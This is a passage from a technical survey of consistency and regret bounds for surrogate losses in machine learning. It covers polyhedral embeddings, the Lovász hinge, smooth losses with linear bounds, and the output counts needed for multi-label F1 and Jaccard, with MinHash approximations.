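where q ranges over all label distributions and L(t; q) is the expected target loss of t. It is consistent for any loss that is lowest for the correct output, with the highest score as the link. Its regret bound has no square root. If a decision is never optimal unless its own probability is at least 1/C, the target regret is at most C times the surrogate regret. For the 0-1 loss C equals the number of outputs, so long sequences are still a problem. The loss also takes more work to compute, because each training step has to solve the max-min problem approximately.

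Like the hinge loss, the max-min loss has kinks, which slow down optimization. Smooth losses avoid this, but their regret bounds usually contain a square root. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gets a linear bound from a smooth convex loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves only outside that range. With two classes whose probabilities differ by θ, the expected loss of an output u on the straight part is a constant minus θu if +1 is more likely. The expected loss is therefore θ lower at 1 than at 0, and by convexity it is at least as high at every negative output as at 0. Mohri and Zhong extend the bound to structured outputs. Because the loss is smooth, they can estimate its gradient from randomly sampled outputs instead of searching through all of them. On sequence tagging with a large vocabulary, this was 23 times faster than a structured support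 vector machine and 17 times faster than a conditional random field.

### Accepting a limited amount of regret

A slightly inconsistent surrogate may be more useful than a consistent one that is too hard to minimize or decode. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, measure the inconsistency of quadratic surrogates whose scores are too restricted to represent the target loss. They look for a level η such that H(ε) is positive for every ε above η. Minimizing the surrogate exactly then guarantees a target regret of at most η.

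Training can at best find the allowed scores closest to the true expected losses. Let ξ(i, j) be the largest error, over all outcomes, that this approximation makes in the difference between the losses of decisions i and j. If the link picks j although i is better, the estimated difference must be zero or have the wrong sign, so the true difference is at most ξ(i, j). For imperfect training, Struminsky and colleagues prove that

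H(ε) ≥ min over pairs i, j of max(0, ε − ξ(i, j))² / (2k·d(i, j)),

where d(i, j) measures how well the allowed scores can separate i from j. (It is the squared length of the vector with 1 at i and −1 at j, after projection onto the allowed scores.) They also give a tighter version. When the scores can represent the loss, every ξ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier bound for consistent surrogates.

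One application is a loss based on a tree of classes. Suppose 1,000 species belong to ten families of 100, and predicting the wrong species has a loss of 0.2 within the right family and 1 otherwise. A model with one score per family can't distinguish species within a family, so its regret may stay at 0.2 even with unlimited data. But its calibration function is much larger, so a surrogate regret of 0.0005 at some input guarantees a target regret below about 0.26. With a separate score for each species, the surrogate is consistent, but the same surrogate regret allows a target regret of 1, the worst possible. The coarse model has the better guarantee until training is accurate enough to benefit from the extra scores.

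Their other case is mean average precision. The consistent surrogate needs outputs for pairs of items and a hard decoding step, so they tried keeping one score per item and sorting by score. For five items, the worst-case regret after perfect training is about 0.08, out of a maximum possible loss of 1. But a computer can search all 120 orders of five items, so the shortcut is needed only for longer lists. The unavoidable regret is larger there, since their lower bound on η rises with the number of items.

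## From 2019: Piecewise-linear losses, their true targets and their error rates

Struminsky and colleagues measured how far an inconsistent surrogate can miss its intended target. In *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019) determined which target such a surrogate is consistent for when it is polyhedral, meaning convex and made of finitely many flat pieces. The hinge, Crammer–Singer and max-margin losses are polyhedral.

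### Reading the target off the corners

A surrogate embeds a target if each decision t has its own output u(t) and two conditions hold:

- For every outcome y, the surrogate loss s(y, u(t)) equals the target loss ℓ(y, t).
- For every label distribution p, the decision t is Bayes-optimal exactly when u(t) minimizes the expected surrogate loss.

The definition can ignore redundant decisions, as long as those that remain include a best one for every p.

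For the two-class hinge loss, the output u = 1 represents the decision +1, and u = −1 represents the decision −1. At u = 1 the hinge loss is 0 if the true class is +1 and 2 if it is −1, and at u = −1 these values swap, so at both outputs the hinge loss is twice the 0-1 loss. The expected hinge loss is minimized at u = 1 exactly when +1 has probability at least 1/2, which is also when +1 is the best decision. The hinge loss therefore embeds twice the 0-1 loss, and the factor of two doesn't affect any decision.

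Every polyhedral loss embeds some target with finitely many decisions. The flat pieces of the loss divide the outputs into regions, and changing p tilts the pieces without moving the places where they meet. Whatever p is, the expected loss has a minimum at one of the corners of these regions. The surrogate losses at the corners thus form a loss matrix, which is the embedded target. (If adding the same constant to all scores changes nothing, there are no corners, but fixing one score at zero creates them.)

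A model can minimize the perceptron loss by outputting zero everywhere. The loss has its only corner at u = 0, so its target has a single decision, whose loss is always zero.

Wang and Scott applied the method to the Weston–Watkins hinge. As Finocchiaro and colleagues recount, a prediction under its target loss is an ordered list of groups of classes, so classes can be tied. With three classes, putting classes 1 and 2 together ahead of class 3 gives a loss of 1 if the true class is 1 or 2, and 4 otherwise. Putting class 1 alone ahead of the other two gives a loss of 0 if the true class is 1, and 3 otherwise. The expected losses are the same as in the earlier example of this hinge, so the tie that made the 0-1 decision fail there is the correct prediction for the embedded target.

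Conversely, every loss matrix has a polyhedral loss that embeds it. The max-min loss from the previous section does this, but it uses one score per outcome, which may be far more than necessary.

A quick way to recognize an embedding is to compare the lowest expected losses that the surrogate and the target can achieve. A surrogate that attains its minimum for every label distribution embeds a target exactly when these two values agree for every distribution. For the hinge loss and twice the 0-1 loss, the lowest expected loss is 2·min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of +1. For the logistic loss, it is the entropy of p, a smooth curve that no target with finitely many decisions can match. The logistic loss is still consistent for the 0-1 loss, so a consistent surrogate need not be an embedding.

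### Building the link

An embedding determines the link only at the outputs u(t), and training rarely lands exactly on one of them. Finocchiaro and colleagues extend the link to all other outputs in four steps:

1. For each label distribution, find the set of outputs that minimize the expected surrogate loss. A polyhedral loss has only finitely many different sets of this kind.
2. Start by allowing every decision at every output.
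3. For each minimizing set, take all outputs closer to it than some ε, and rule out the decisions whose own outputs lie outside the set.
4. At each output, let the link return any decision that remains.

If ε is small enough, at least one decision remains at every output, and the resulting link is calibrated. For the hinge loss, ε can be as large as 1. At ε = 1, the link must map outputs above zero to +1 and outputs below zero to −1, which is the usual sign link.

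More generally, a link for a polyhedral loss is calibrated exactly when the outputs that lead to a wrong decision are at least some fixed distance from the minimizers. The earlier example, which returned +1 only for hinge outputs of at least 1, left no such distance. A threshold of 0.9 would be consistent, but the target regret could be about ten times the surrogate regret. If +1 is more likely than −1 by θ, an output just below 0.9 has a surrogate regret of about 0.1θ and a target regret of θ. With a threshold of zero, the target regret never exceeds the surrogate regret.

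Links that look reasonable can fail in less obvious ways. The usual link for the binary-encoded abstention loss abstains when any output is within 1/2 of zero. Finocchiaro and colleagues also propose abstaining when the absolute values of the outputs add up to at most 1. In their illustration, which has two outputs, this link is calibrated and abstains on half of the square between −1 and 1, while the usual link abstains on three quarters. With three outputs, it isn't calibrated. If the classes with signs +++ and +−− each have probability 1/2, then for small δ > 0 the output (1, δ, −δ) has an expected loss of 1 + δ, just above the minimum of 1. But its absolute values add up to more than 1, so the link returns the class ++−, which never occurs.

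### What top-k losses optimize

Some image classifiers return k labels, and their answer counts as correct if the true label is among them. The best decision is to list the k most likely classes. Several proposed surrogates are piecewise linear, and one of them is

max(0, 1 − u(y) + the average of the k highest scores among the other classes).

Yang and Koyejo showed that these surrogates are inconsistent and suggested that perhaps no convex, piecewise-linear loss could be consistent. A later analysis, which Finocchiaro and colleagues summarize, identified the surrogates' targets. For the loss above, the decision is a set T of at most k labels. The target loss is 0 if T contains the true label and (k + 1)/(k + 1 − |T|) otherwise, where |T| is the number of labels in T. For k = 1, this is the Crammer–Singer loss with its option to abstain.

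Suppose k = 2 and four classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15.

| Labels returned | Scores | Loss if the true label is missing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Class 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Classes 1 and 2 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.90 |

The surrogate is lowest when the model scores class 1 above the rest and leaves the rest tied. The same scores are optimal if classes 2 and 3 exchange probabilities, although the best pair is then classes 1 and 3, so no link can return the right pair in both cases. With k = 2, the loss yields the right pair whenever the second most likely class is more probable than all the less likely classes combined. The loss could also suit a designer who can use the place it leaves empty, for example to show an advertisement in search results.

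Since every loss matrix has a consistent polyhedral surrogate, one must exist for top-k classification too. The general construction gives

max( u[1], max over m > k of [1 − k/m + (u[1] + … + u[m])/m] ) − u(y),

where u[i] is the i-th highest score and m runs up to the number of classes. If the chosen k classes have scores of 1 and the others 0, this is 0 when the true class is among the chosen ones and 1 when it isn't. The natural link, which returns the k classes with the highest scores, is calibrated.

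### The Lovász hinge

In image segmentation, a model labels every pixel as foreground or background. Designers often judge the result by a loss f(S) that depends on the whole set S of mislabeled pixels. The Jaccard loss, for example, is 1 minus the ratio of the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true foreground to the number in at least one of them.

Yu and Blaschko designed the Lovász hinge for submodular f, which means that an extra mistake adds no more to the loss when there are already other mistakes than it would without them. The surrogate computes a hinge loss max(0, 1 − u(i)y(i)) for each pixel i and sorts the pixels from largest hinge loss to smallest. It then multiplies each pixel's hinge loss by the increase in f when that pixel joins the ones before it, and adds up the results. This sum is convex because f is submodular.

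If every mistake adds a fixed amount to f regardless of the others, f is modular. The target is then a weighted Hamming loss, and the Lovász hinge is a weighted sum of ordinary hinge losses, which is consistent for that target. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve, 2025) shows that if f is the same function for every true labelling, the Lovász hinge is consistent only when f is modular, whatever link the designer chooses.

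An example with two pixels shows why. Let f be 0, 1 or 1.5 for zero, one or two wrong pixels. Suppose both pixels are foreground with probability 0.325, and each of the other three labellings has probability 0.225. Predicting foreground for both is the best decision, with an expected target loss of 0.79. The corresponding output (1, 1) has an expected surrogate loss of 1.575. At (0, 0), both hinge losses are 1 whatever the true labels are, so the surrogate loss is the value of f for two pixels, 1.5. The output (0, 0) is therefore better, and by symmetry it is also optimal when any other labelling has the probability of 0.325. A link can map (0, 0) to only one of the four labellings, so it gives the wrong decision in the other three cases. In general, guessing at random has an expected surrogate loss of twice the average of f, which exceeds the loss at (0, 0) unless f is modular.

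The target that the Lovász hinge does embed lets the model predict foreground, predict background or abstain for each pixel. Its loss is

f(wrong pixels) + f(wrong pixels and abstentions).

An abstention counts as correct in the first term and as a mistake in the second. Without abstentions, the loss is twice the original target.

The obvious link, which abstains on each pixel whose output is close to zero, is not consistent in general. If both pixels are foreground with probability 0.357 and each other labelling has probability 0.214, then all outputs on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are equally good. With a threshold of 1/2, the link maps the nearly optimal output (0.51, 0.49) to predicting foreground for the first pixel and abstaining on the second. That decision has an expected embedded target loss of 1.64, compared with 1.5 for abstaining on both pixels or predicting foreground for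 both.

The consistent links in the 2025 paper treat the pixels jointly. They sort the k pixels by the size of their outputs, capped at 1, and look for gaps of at least 1/k between neighbouring values, including the gap above the largest value and the gap below the smallest. The model predicts labels for the pixels above one such gap and abstains on those below it. If several gaps are wide enough, the link uses the one whose midpoint is closest to a number τ that the designer sets. The same link works for every f that is submodular, never falls when mistakes are added and is zero when there are none, even if f depends on the true labels.

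Finocchiaro and colleagues trained a segmentation network on Pascal VOC photographs, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, using the Lovász hinge for the Jaccard loss. The table gives results for one task, separating any object from the background. Accuracy and overlap (1 minus the Jaccard loss) cover only the pixels where the model made a prediction.

| τ | Share of pixels abstained on | Accuracy | Overlap |
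|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 87.91% | 0.641 |
| 0.5 | 0.89% | 88.25% | 0.648 |
| 0.75 | 1.59% | 88.50% | 0.653 |
| 1 | 5.58% | 89.85% | 0.683 |

These figures imply that, at τ = 1, the model would have been wrong on roughly 45% of the pixels where it abstained, compared with 12% of all pixels. It therefore abstained mostly where its prediction was little better than a coin toss. But about four fifths of its errors were on pixels where even the most cautious link did not abstain.

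The Jaccard loss is harder to analyse because f depends on which pixels are truly foreground. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the Lovász hinge with the sign link is inconsistent for the Jaccard loss when there are three or more pixels. They leave open whether another link could make it consistent. For images with several classes, they combine the Lovász hinge with the binary encoding of classes and obtain a consistent loss with an option to abstain. Their guarantee doesn't cover the usual multiclass target, which averages the Jaccard losses of the separate classes.

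### When elicitation is enough

The diagnoses above rely on indirect elicitation, a condition from the analysis of multiclass losses. It requires the set N(u) of label distributions for which an output u is optimal to fit inside the set Q(t) for a single decision t. This condition is easier to check than calibration because it involves only exact minimizers, but in general it is weaker.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that if a polyhedral loss meets the condition, some link makes it consistent. The designer may have to change the link, as with the hinge loss thresholded at 1.

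Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, show that the condition can fail to guarantee consistency for other convex losses. One of their examples is the two-class loss

(1 − yu)² + |u|,

with the option to abstain at a cost of 1/4. The output u = 0 is optimal when the probability of +1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, which is exactly when abstaining is best. Positive outputs are optimal only above 3/4 and negative ones only below 1/4, so the condition holds and leaves no choice of link. But at a probability of 1/2, the output 0.001 has an expected loss within about 0.001 of the minimum, and the link predicts +1 instead of abstaining.

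The kink at zero causes this failure. Khurana and colleagues prove that indirect elicitation does imply consistency for differentiable convex losses with a single output. Their proof assumes that for each outcome, the outputs with the lowest loss form a non-empty, bounded set.

They use this result to construct a smooth loss for star ratings. Let h(x) be x²/2 for x between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1/2 elsewhere. Up to a change of sign, their losses for one, two and three stars are h(x + 2), x²/2 and h(x − 2). The link returns one star below −1, three stars above 1 and two stars in between. The expected loss has zero slope at x = −1 exactly when one star has probability 1/2, the probability at which the best decision under the distance loss changes. For the customer with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the best output is −0.2, so the link correctly returns two stars.

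With two outputs, even a differentiable loss can satisfy the condition and still be inconsistent. In the counterexample, there are three outcomes, decision A always costs 1, and decision B costs 2, 1 or 0 depending on the outcome. B is therefore best when outcome 1 is no more likely than outcome 3. The surrogate losses are

- s(1, u) = u₁² + u₁ + u₂² + 2u₂
- s(2, u) = 2u₁² + u₁ + 2u₂² + 2u₂
- s(3, u) = 3u₁² − u₁ + u₂² − 2u₂

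The output (0, 0) is optimal whenever outcome 3 has probability 1/2, regardless of how the other half is split between outcomes 1 and 2. B is a best decision for all of these distributions, so the link must return B at (0, 0). But A is equally good at (1/2, 0, 1/2). If the probabilities change slightly to (0.55, 0, 0.45), A becomes the only best decision, and the best output moves to about (−0.03, −0.10), where the link must return A. This output is also close to optimal at (0, 1/2, 1/2), with a surrogate regret of 0.017, although A's expected loss there is 1/2 higher than B's. Smaller changes from (1/2, 0, 1/2) bring this surrogate regret arbitrarily close to zero, so no link is calibrated.

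The problem is that N(0, 0) touches the boundary between the decisions at one end and lies away from it elsewhere. Khurana and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition, that all distributions in the same N(u) must have exactly the same set of best decisions. They prove this condition guarantees consistency for differentiable convex losses with any number of outputs, under the same assumption about minimizers. The condition is also necessary if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

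The stronger condition gives a short proof for the squared-error regression that earlier sections used for ranking and structured outputs. An output u is optimal only for distributions whose average features equal u. Those averages determine the expected loss of every decision up to a shared constant, so all distributions in N(u) have the same best decisions. The assumption about minimizers excludes some familiar losses. When the outcome is certain, for example, the logistic loss has no minimizer and the squared hinge has an unbounded set of them. Both are calibrated for the 0-1 loss, so the theorem could probably be extended to cover more losses.

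### Why the usual smooth losses have slower rates

For two classes, the hinge loss limits the error regret to the surrogate regret, while the common smooth losses allow something of the order of its square root. The same division appears with general targets. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every consistent pair of a polyhedral loss and a link has a constant c such that

target regret ≤ c · surrogate regret

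for every model and data distribution.

To see why, fix an output u and consider the region of label distributions p that share a best decision and a minimizing output. The surrogate and target regrets of u are both linear in p over this region, which has finitely many corners, so a bound that holds at the corners holds throughout. If u leads to a wrong decision at a corner, calibration keeps u at least ε away from the minimizers there. Its surrogate regret is then at least some positive amount, while its target regret is at most the largest difference in the loss matrix. The constant c is smaller if the link keeps wrong decisions further from the minimizers.

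According to *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025), Frongillo and Waggoner proved that no loss that is locally both strongly convex and smooth (meaning its slope changes at a limited rate) can have a surrogate regret bound better than a square root.

The reason is how the best output changes near a decision boundary. Suppose +1 is more likely than −1 by a small margin θ, so that a wrong decision has an error regret of θ. Under the hinge loss, the best output is 1 however small θ is. The expected loss rises at a rate of θ over the distance of 1 from there to the boundary at u = 0, so a wrong decision has a surrogate regret of at least θ. Under the squared loss, the best output is θ itself, so the distance to the boundary shrinks with θ, and a wrong decision may have a surrogate regret of only θ².

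The square root seems to come from the presence of curvature near zero, whereas Mohri and Zhong attribute it to "vanishing curvature" there. The squared and logistic losses are curved at zero, which lets their best output move gradually across the boundary. The hinge loss has no curvature there, so its best output jumps.

A linear bound does not by itself make training faster. On convex problems, gradient methods typically bring a smooth loss to within the order of 1/T of its minimum after T steps, but they bring a loss with kinks to within the order of 1/√T. The smooth loss's square-root bound turns its 1/T into 1/√T, so both losses give the same guarantee for the target. A smooth loss with a linear bound would keep the 1/T rate. Ignoring constants, its guarantee after 10,000 steps would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

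### Smooth losses with linear bounds

Cao and colleagues prove that such a loss exists for every finite loss matrix. They start from a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which equals F(u) − u(y) with F(u) = log Σ exp(u(j)), and build the target's costs into it:

s(y, u) = min over π of F(u + Σ π(t) ℓ(·, t)) − u(y) + a constant for each y.

Here π gives each decision a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and ℓ(·, t) is the column of costs for decision t. Cao and colleagues call the result a convolutional Fenchel–Young loss, because the minimum over π combines two functions by infimal convolution. The link returns the decision with the largest weight.

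The linear bound follows because the surrogate regret splits into two parts:

surrogate regret = cross-entropy regret at the shifted scores + Σ π(t) · target regret of t.

The first part is never negative. With N decisions, the largest weight is at least 1/N, so the target regret of the chosen decision is at most N times the surrogate regret. This argument resembles Ramaswamy and Agarwal's about weighted averages of columns, but the new loss is smooth and its scores are unconstrained.

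N can be very large for structured outputs. Cao and colleagues reduce the factor to the affine dimension of the loss matrix plus 1, by choosing weights that are zero for most decisions. For the Hamming loss on 20 bits, the factor falls from 1,048,576 to 21. The surrogate is smooth if the base loss comes from a strongly convex function of the probabilities, as cross-entropy and squared error do. Computing the loss requires solving for π at every training step. Under the 0-1 loss, this takes little more than sorting the scores, and the link picks the highest one. Other targets may need a harder calculation.

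With two classes, the minimum has a simple formula. Let v be the score of the true class minus the score of the other. The loss based on cross-entropy works out as

- log(1 + exp(1 − v)) for v above 1
- 1/2 + log 2 − v/2 for v between −1 and 1
- 1 + log(1 + exp(−1 − v)) for v below −1

The loss is a straight line near the decision boundary and a shifted logistic loss outside. The slopes match where the pieces meet, so there are no kinks. If +1 has probability p above 1/2, the best difference between the scores of +1 and −1 is log(p/(1 − p)) + 1, and below 1/2 it is log(p/(1 − p)) − 1. As p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the best difference jumps from −1.04 to 1.04. This jump produces the linear bound, as with the hinge loss. The loss avoids a square-root bound because it is not strongly convex near the boundary.

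Outside the gap, designers can still compute p from the best output. Cao and colleagues prove in general that their losses let designers recover the average features, which for cross-entropy are the class probabilities. Ramaswamy and colleagues had conjectured that a loss could not combine such recovery with a linear bound.

The linear-core losses of Mohri and Zhong have the same straight middle section. Their smooth tails can come from any differentiable convex function whose slope at zero is positive. With the logistic function, the two-class version is exactly twice the loss above. The two constructions differ for structured outputs, where Mohri and Zhong give an explicit formula and use the highest score as the link, which makes their fast sampling method possible.

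Mohri and Zhong's two-class bound has a constant of 1 and accounts for the hypothesis set, if the model can produce any real output at each input. The bound still includes the minimizability gap, and the faster optimization rate assumes a convex training problem, so neither guarantee fully applies to neural networks.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels concentrated on certain kinds of images, their loss outperformed cross-entropy by 2.6%. They attribute the improvement to its constant slope near the boundary. That is plausible, but the experiment tested robustness to label noise, which the linear bound doesn't cover.

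## 2021–2026: When exact recovery needs too many outputs

Reshaping a loss can improve its regret bound but doesn't reduce the number of outputs the target requires. For one widely used score, that number roughly doubles with each added label, so designers have to settle for a guarantee weaker than consistency.

### Counting outputs from a statistic

Sometimes designers want a statistic, such as the variance of tomorrow's electricity demand, instead of a decision, and there is no loss matrix to analyse. The lower bound that Finocchiaro and colleagues published in 2021 also covers these cases. It uses a condition called indirect elicitation, which requires all label distributions with the same optimal output to share a correct answer. Every consistent surrogate that attains its minimum satisfies this condition.

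With d outputs, the correct answer must therefore stay the same along a flat slice through each label distribution, as in the earlier argument for loss matrices.

Computing the variance of a quantity y with possible values 0, 1 and 2 requires two outputs. With only one, the slice would contain a line across the triangle of label distributions, and the variance would have to be constant along it. The variance is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y. Both means change at constant rates along a line, so the variance is curved unless the mean of y stays fixed, in which case the mean of y² must stay fixed too. But with three possible values, these two means determine the distribution, so no such line exists. Two outputs are enough because squared error on y and y² estimates both means, and the link can compute the variance from them.

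The same method shows that conditional value at risk, a financial measure that averages the worst outcomes (the worst 5%, for example), needs at least two outputs. Finocchiaro and colleagues conjecture that it needs three.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal's earlier bound requires a loss matrix and can be lower, as it was for abstention. It can already be strong where many decisions tie, and the 2026 results below rely on it.

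### Two scores that disagree under uncertainty

In multi-label classification, each input has a set of labels, such as the tags on a photo. Two common scores compare a predicted set B with the true set A:

F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The F1 and Jaccard scores both equal 1 if the sets A and B are both empty. In image segmentation, the Jaccard score is called intersection over union. The size of the union is |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|, so Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1) for every pair of sets. The two scores therefore rank all predictions in the same order if the true set is known.

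Suppose, however, that a photo shows one animal, which is a wolf with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4.

| Predicted tags | F1 if wolf, if dog | Expected F1 | Jaccard if wolf, if dog | Expected Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1, 0 | 0.60 | 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0, 1 | 0.40 |
| wolf and dog | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.67 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 |

Predicting a second label along with "wolf" gives the highest expected F1, but predicting "wolf" alone gives the highest expected Jaccard score. The formula that converts F1 to Jaccard lowers a partial match from 2/3 to 1/2 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Because the formula is nonlinear, it does not hold for averages. Predicting "wolf" alone has an expected F1 of 0.60, which the formula converts to 0.43, but its expected Jaccard score is also 0.60.

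Deciding on each tag separately, which is best for the Hamming loss, can be worse than either. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, prove that with more than two tags, deciding this way can reduce the expected F1 by up to 0.5. If the animal is equally likely to be a wolf, a dog or a fox, each tag has a probability of only 1/3, so the model predicts no tags and scores zero, whereas predicting all three would score 0.5.

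### F1: a few hundred outputs for 20 tags

Let q(j, k) be the probability that tag j is present and the photo has k tags in total. The expected F1 of a non-empty set B with b tags is

Σ 2q(j, k)/(k + b), summed over the tags j in B and all sizes k.

With s tags there are s² of these probabilities. Zhang, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2020), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for the Multi-Label F-Measure*, train one logistic output for each, plus one for the probability that the photo has no tags. For each set size b, the link can score every tag by its share of the sum and keep the b highest-scoring tags. It then picks the size with the highest total. This takes on the order of s³ steps, although there are 2^s possible sets.

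The target regret is at most √(2(1 + ln s) · surrogate regret). For s = 20 tags, a surrogate regret of 0.0001 limits the loss in F1 to 0.028. In a simulation with six tags, where a linear model could represent the probabilities, the method approached the best possible F1 as the training data grew. The advantage is less certain on real data, where Waegeman and colleagues compared an exact method of this kind with approximate ones and found neither kind clearly better, partly because the exact method has more quantities to estimate.

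For 20 tags, the surrogate has 401 outputs. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Rank and Convex Calibration Dimension Lower Bounds for the Multi-Label F1 Loss*, lowers the upper bound to s² − s + 1, or 381. A photo with 20 tags has every tag, so the 20 probabilities q(j, 20) are all equal and one output can replace them. One more output is redundant because the probabilities of the different sizes sum to 1.

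Zhang also proves that the number of outputs must grow like s². The proof constructs a case in which many decisions tie. If the true number of tags is fixed, adding a tag to the prediction leaves the expected F1 unchanged when that tag's probability is half the current score. With 20 tags, the construction makes six likely enough to belong in every best prediction and gives the other 14 this neutral probability. All 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways of adding the optional tags then tie. There are only 140 independent ways to break the tie (14 optional tags times ten possible sizes of the true set), and at least that many outputs are needed. The exact number for 20 tags is unknown but lies between 140 and 381.

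### Jaccard: at least half a million

The denominator of F1 depends only on the sizes of the two sets, whereas the Jaccard denominator depends on which tags they contain. The probabilities q(j, k) are therefore not enough to calculate the expected Jaccard score. *Exponential Convex Calibration Dimension for the Multi-Label Jaccard Measure* (Zhang, 2026) gives a lower bound of 2^(s−1) and an upper bound of 2^s − 1 on the number of outputs needed. For 20 tags, the bounds are 524,288 and 1,048,575. Designers can reach the upper bound by estimating the probability of every set.

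The lower bound again comes from a tie. Here is the tie for three tags a, b and c, where each entry is a Jaccard score.

| True set | Probability | Predict none | Predict a | Predict ab | Predict ac | Predict abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13/34 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 6/34 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| ab | 6/34 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| ac | 6/34 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
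| abc | 3/34 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Expected score | | 13/34 | 13/34 | 13/34 | 13/34 | 13/34 |

The general construction has three steps:

1. Every non-empty true set contains tag a. A true set with d other tags gets a weight proportional to 1/d!, which is why abc has half the probability of ab. Zhang proves that with these weights all 2^(s−1) predictions that contain a have the same expected score.
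2. Adding a to a non-empty prediction that lacks it always raises the score, so no such prediction can be among the best. The probability of "none" is just high enough for the empty prediction to join the tie.
3. The columns of scores for the tied predictions are linearly independent. Only one set of probabilities over these outcomes can then give them all the same expected score, so any change in the probabilities breaks the tie.

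There are 2^(s−1) + 1 tied predictions and equally many possible outcomes, so Ramaswamy and Agarwal's bound gives 2^(s−1) outputs, or 4 for three tags.

Finocchiaro and colleagues had left open whether a different link could make the Lovász hinge consistent for the Jaccard loss. The result also implies that no link can do so for images of any realistic size, because a 256-by-256 image would need at least 2^65,535 outputs and the Lovász hinge has only one per pixel.

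The bound applies to surrogates that must work for every label distribution. If the tags are independent given the input, far less information is enough. Zhang cites a consistent method for this case that Dai and Li published in 2023. But independence is a strong assumption for neighbouring pixels.

### What a small tolerance buys

Struminsky and colleagues calculated how much regret remains when an inconsistent surrogate is minimized perfectly. Zhang uses the same idea to avoid the exponential count, starting with the F1 surrogate. Let δ be the highest expected F1 that any prediction achieves. The Jaccard score never exceeds F1, so the best expected Jaccard score is at most δ. The function F1/(2 − F1) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the prediction that is best for F1 has an expected Jaccard score of at least δ/(2 − δ). Its Jaccard regret is therefore at most

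δ − δ/(2 − δ) = δ(1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

This bound is largest at δ = 2 − √2, where it equals 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. Waegeman and colleagues, using a slightly different convention for empty sets, had an earlier bound of 1 − δ/2, which is never below 0.5. If the prediction has some F1 regret, the new bound rises by at most that amount.

The wolf example shows that there is little room for improvement. If the probability of a wolf is just under 2/3, predicting both animals is still best for F1, but its Jaccard score is 1/2 when the best possible score is nearly 2/3, a regret of almost 0.167.

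Zhang gets below that level with MinHash, a technique for comparing large sets quickly. MinHash puts the tags in a random order and represents each set by its first tag in that order. Two sets have the same representative exactly when the first tag of their union belongs to both, and the probability of this is their Jaccard score. In the more compact of Zhang's two versions, each random order also gives every tag a random sign, +1 or −1, and a set's feature is the sign of its representative. If two sets share a representative, the product of their features is 1. Otherwise the product is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average product over many orders approximates the Jaccard score.

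The model has one output per random order and learns the average features by squared-error regression. The link picks the set whose features best match the outputs. For a tolerance α, the required number of outputs is of order s/α². These are the guarantees for 20 tags:

| Method | Outputs | Largest Jaccard regret after perfect training | Fast exact link known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability of every set | 1,048,575 | 0 | No |
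| F1 surrogate | 401 | 0.172 | Yes |
| MinHash, α = 0.1 | 23,290 | 0.10 | No |
| MinHash, α = 0.05 | 93,159 | 0.05 | No |

With the MinHash counts, a random draw of orders and signs works with probability at least 1/2. Good features therefore exist, but designers may have to draw more than once. With 20 tags and a tolerance below about 0.015, the formula gives more outputs than estimating every probability would need. The saving is much larger with more tags. For 100 tags and a tolerance of 0.1, about 112,000 outputs are enough, whereas consistency requires at least 2⁹⁹.

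Decoding remains a problem because the MinHash link may have to search all 2^s sets. Chierichetti and colleagues showed in 2010 that finding the set with the best average Jaccard score is computationally hard, even when the label distribution is an explicit list of outcomes. So for most applications with many tags, the F1 surrogate may be more practical despite its larger regret.

### Fewer outputs for the most likely class

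Another way to use fewer outputs is to give up the guarantee for some label distributions. Nueve and colleagues studied this tradeoff for the surrogates described earlier, whose best output is a weighted average of class corners and whose link picks the nearest corner.

Suppose the classes are the six possible orders of three items, and each corner lists the ranks of A, B and C. In the earlier example, 60% of judges ranked the items A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so the nearest corner is the one for the order B, A, C. No judge gave that order, so its probability is zero.

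Such a hallucination is possible whenever a point is nearest to one class's corner but is also a weighted average of the other corners. The six orders are the corners of a regular hexagon, and these points fill a third of it. With n classes and fewer than n − 1 output dimensions, some point remains a weighted average of the other corners whichever corner is removed. Whatever class the link returns at that point, some label distribution leads to the point while giving that class zero probability.

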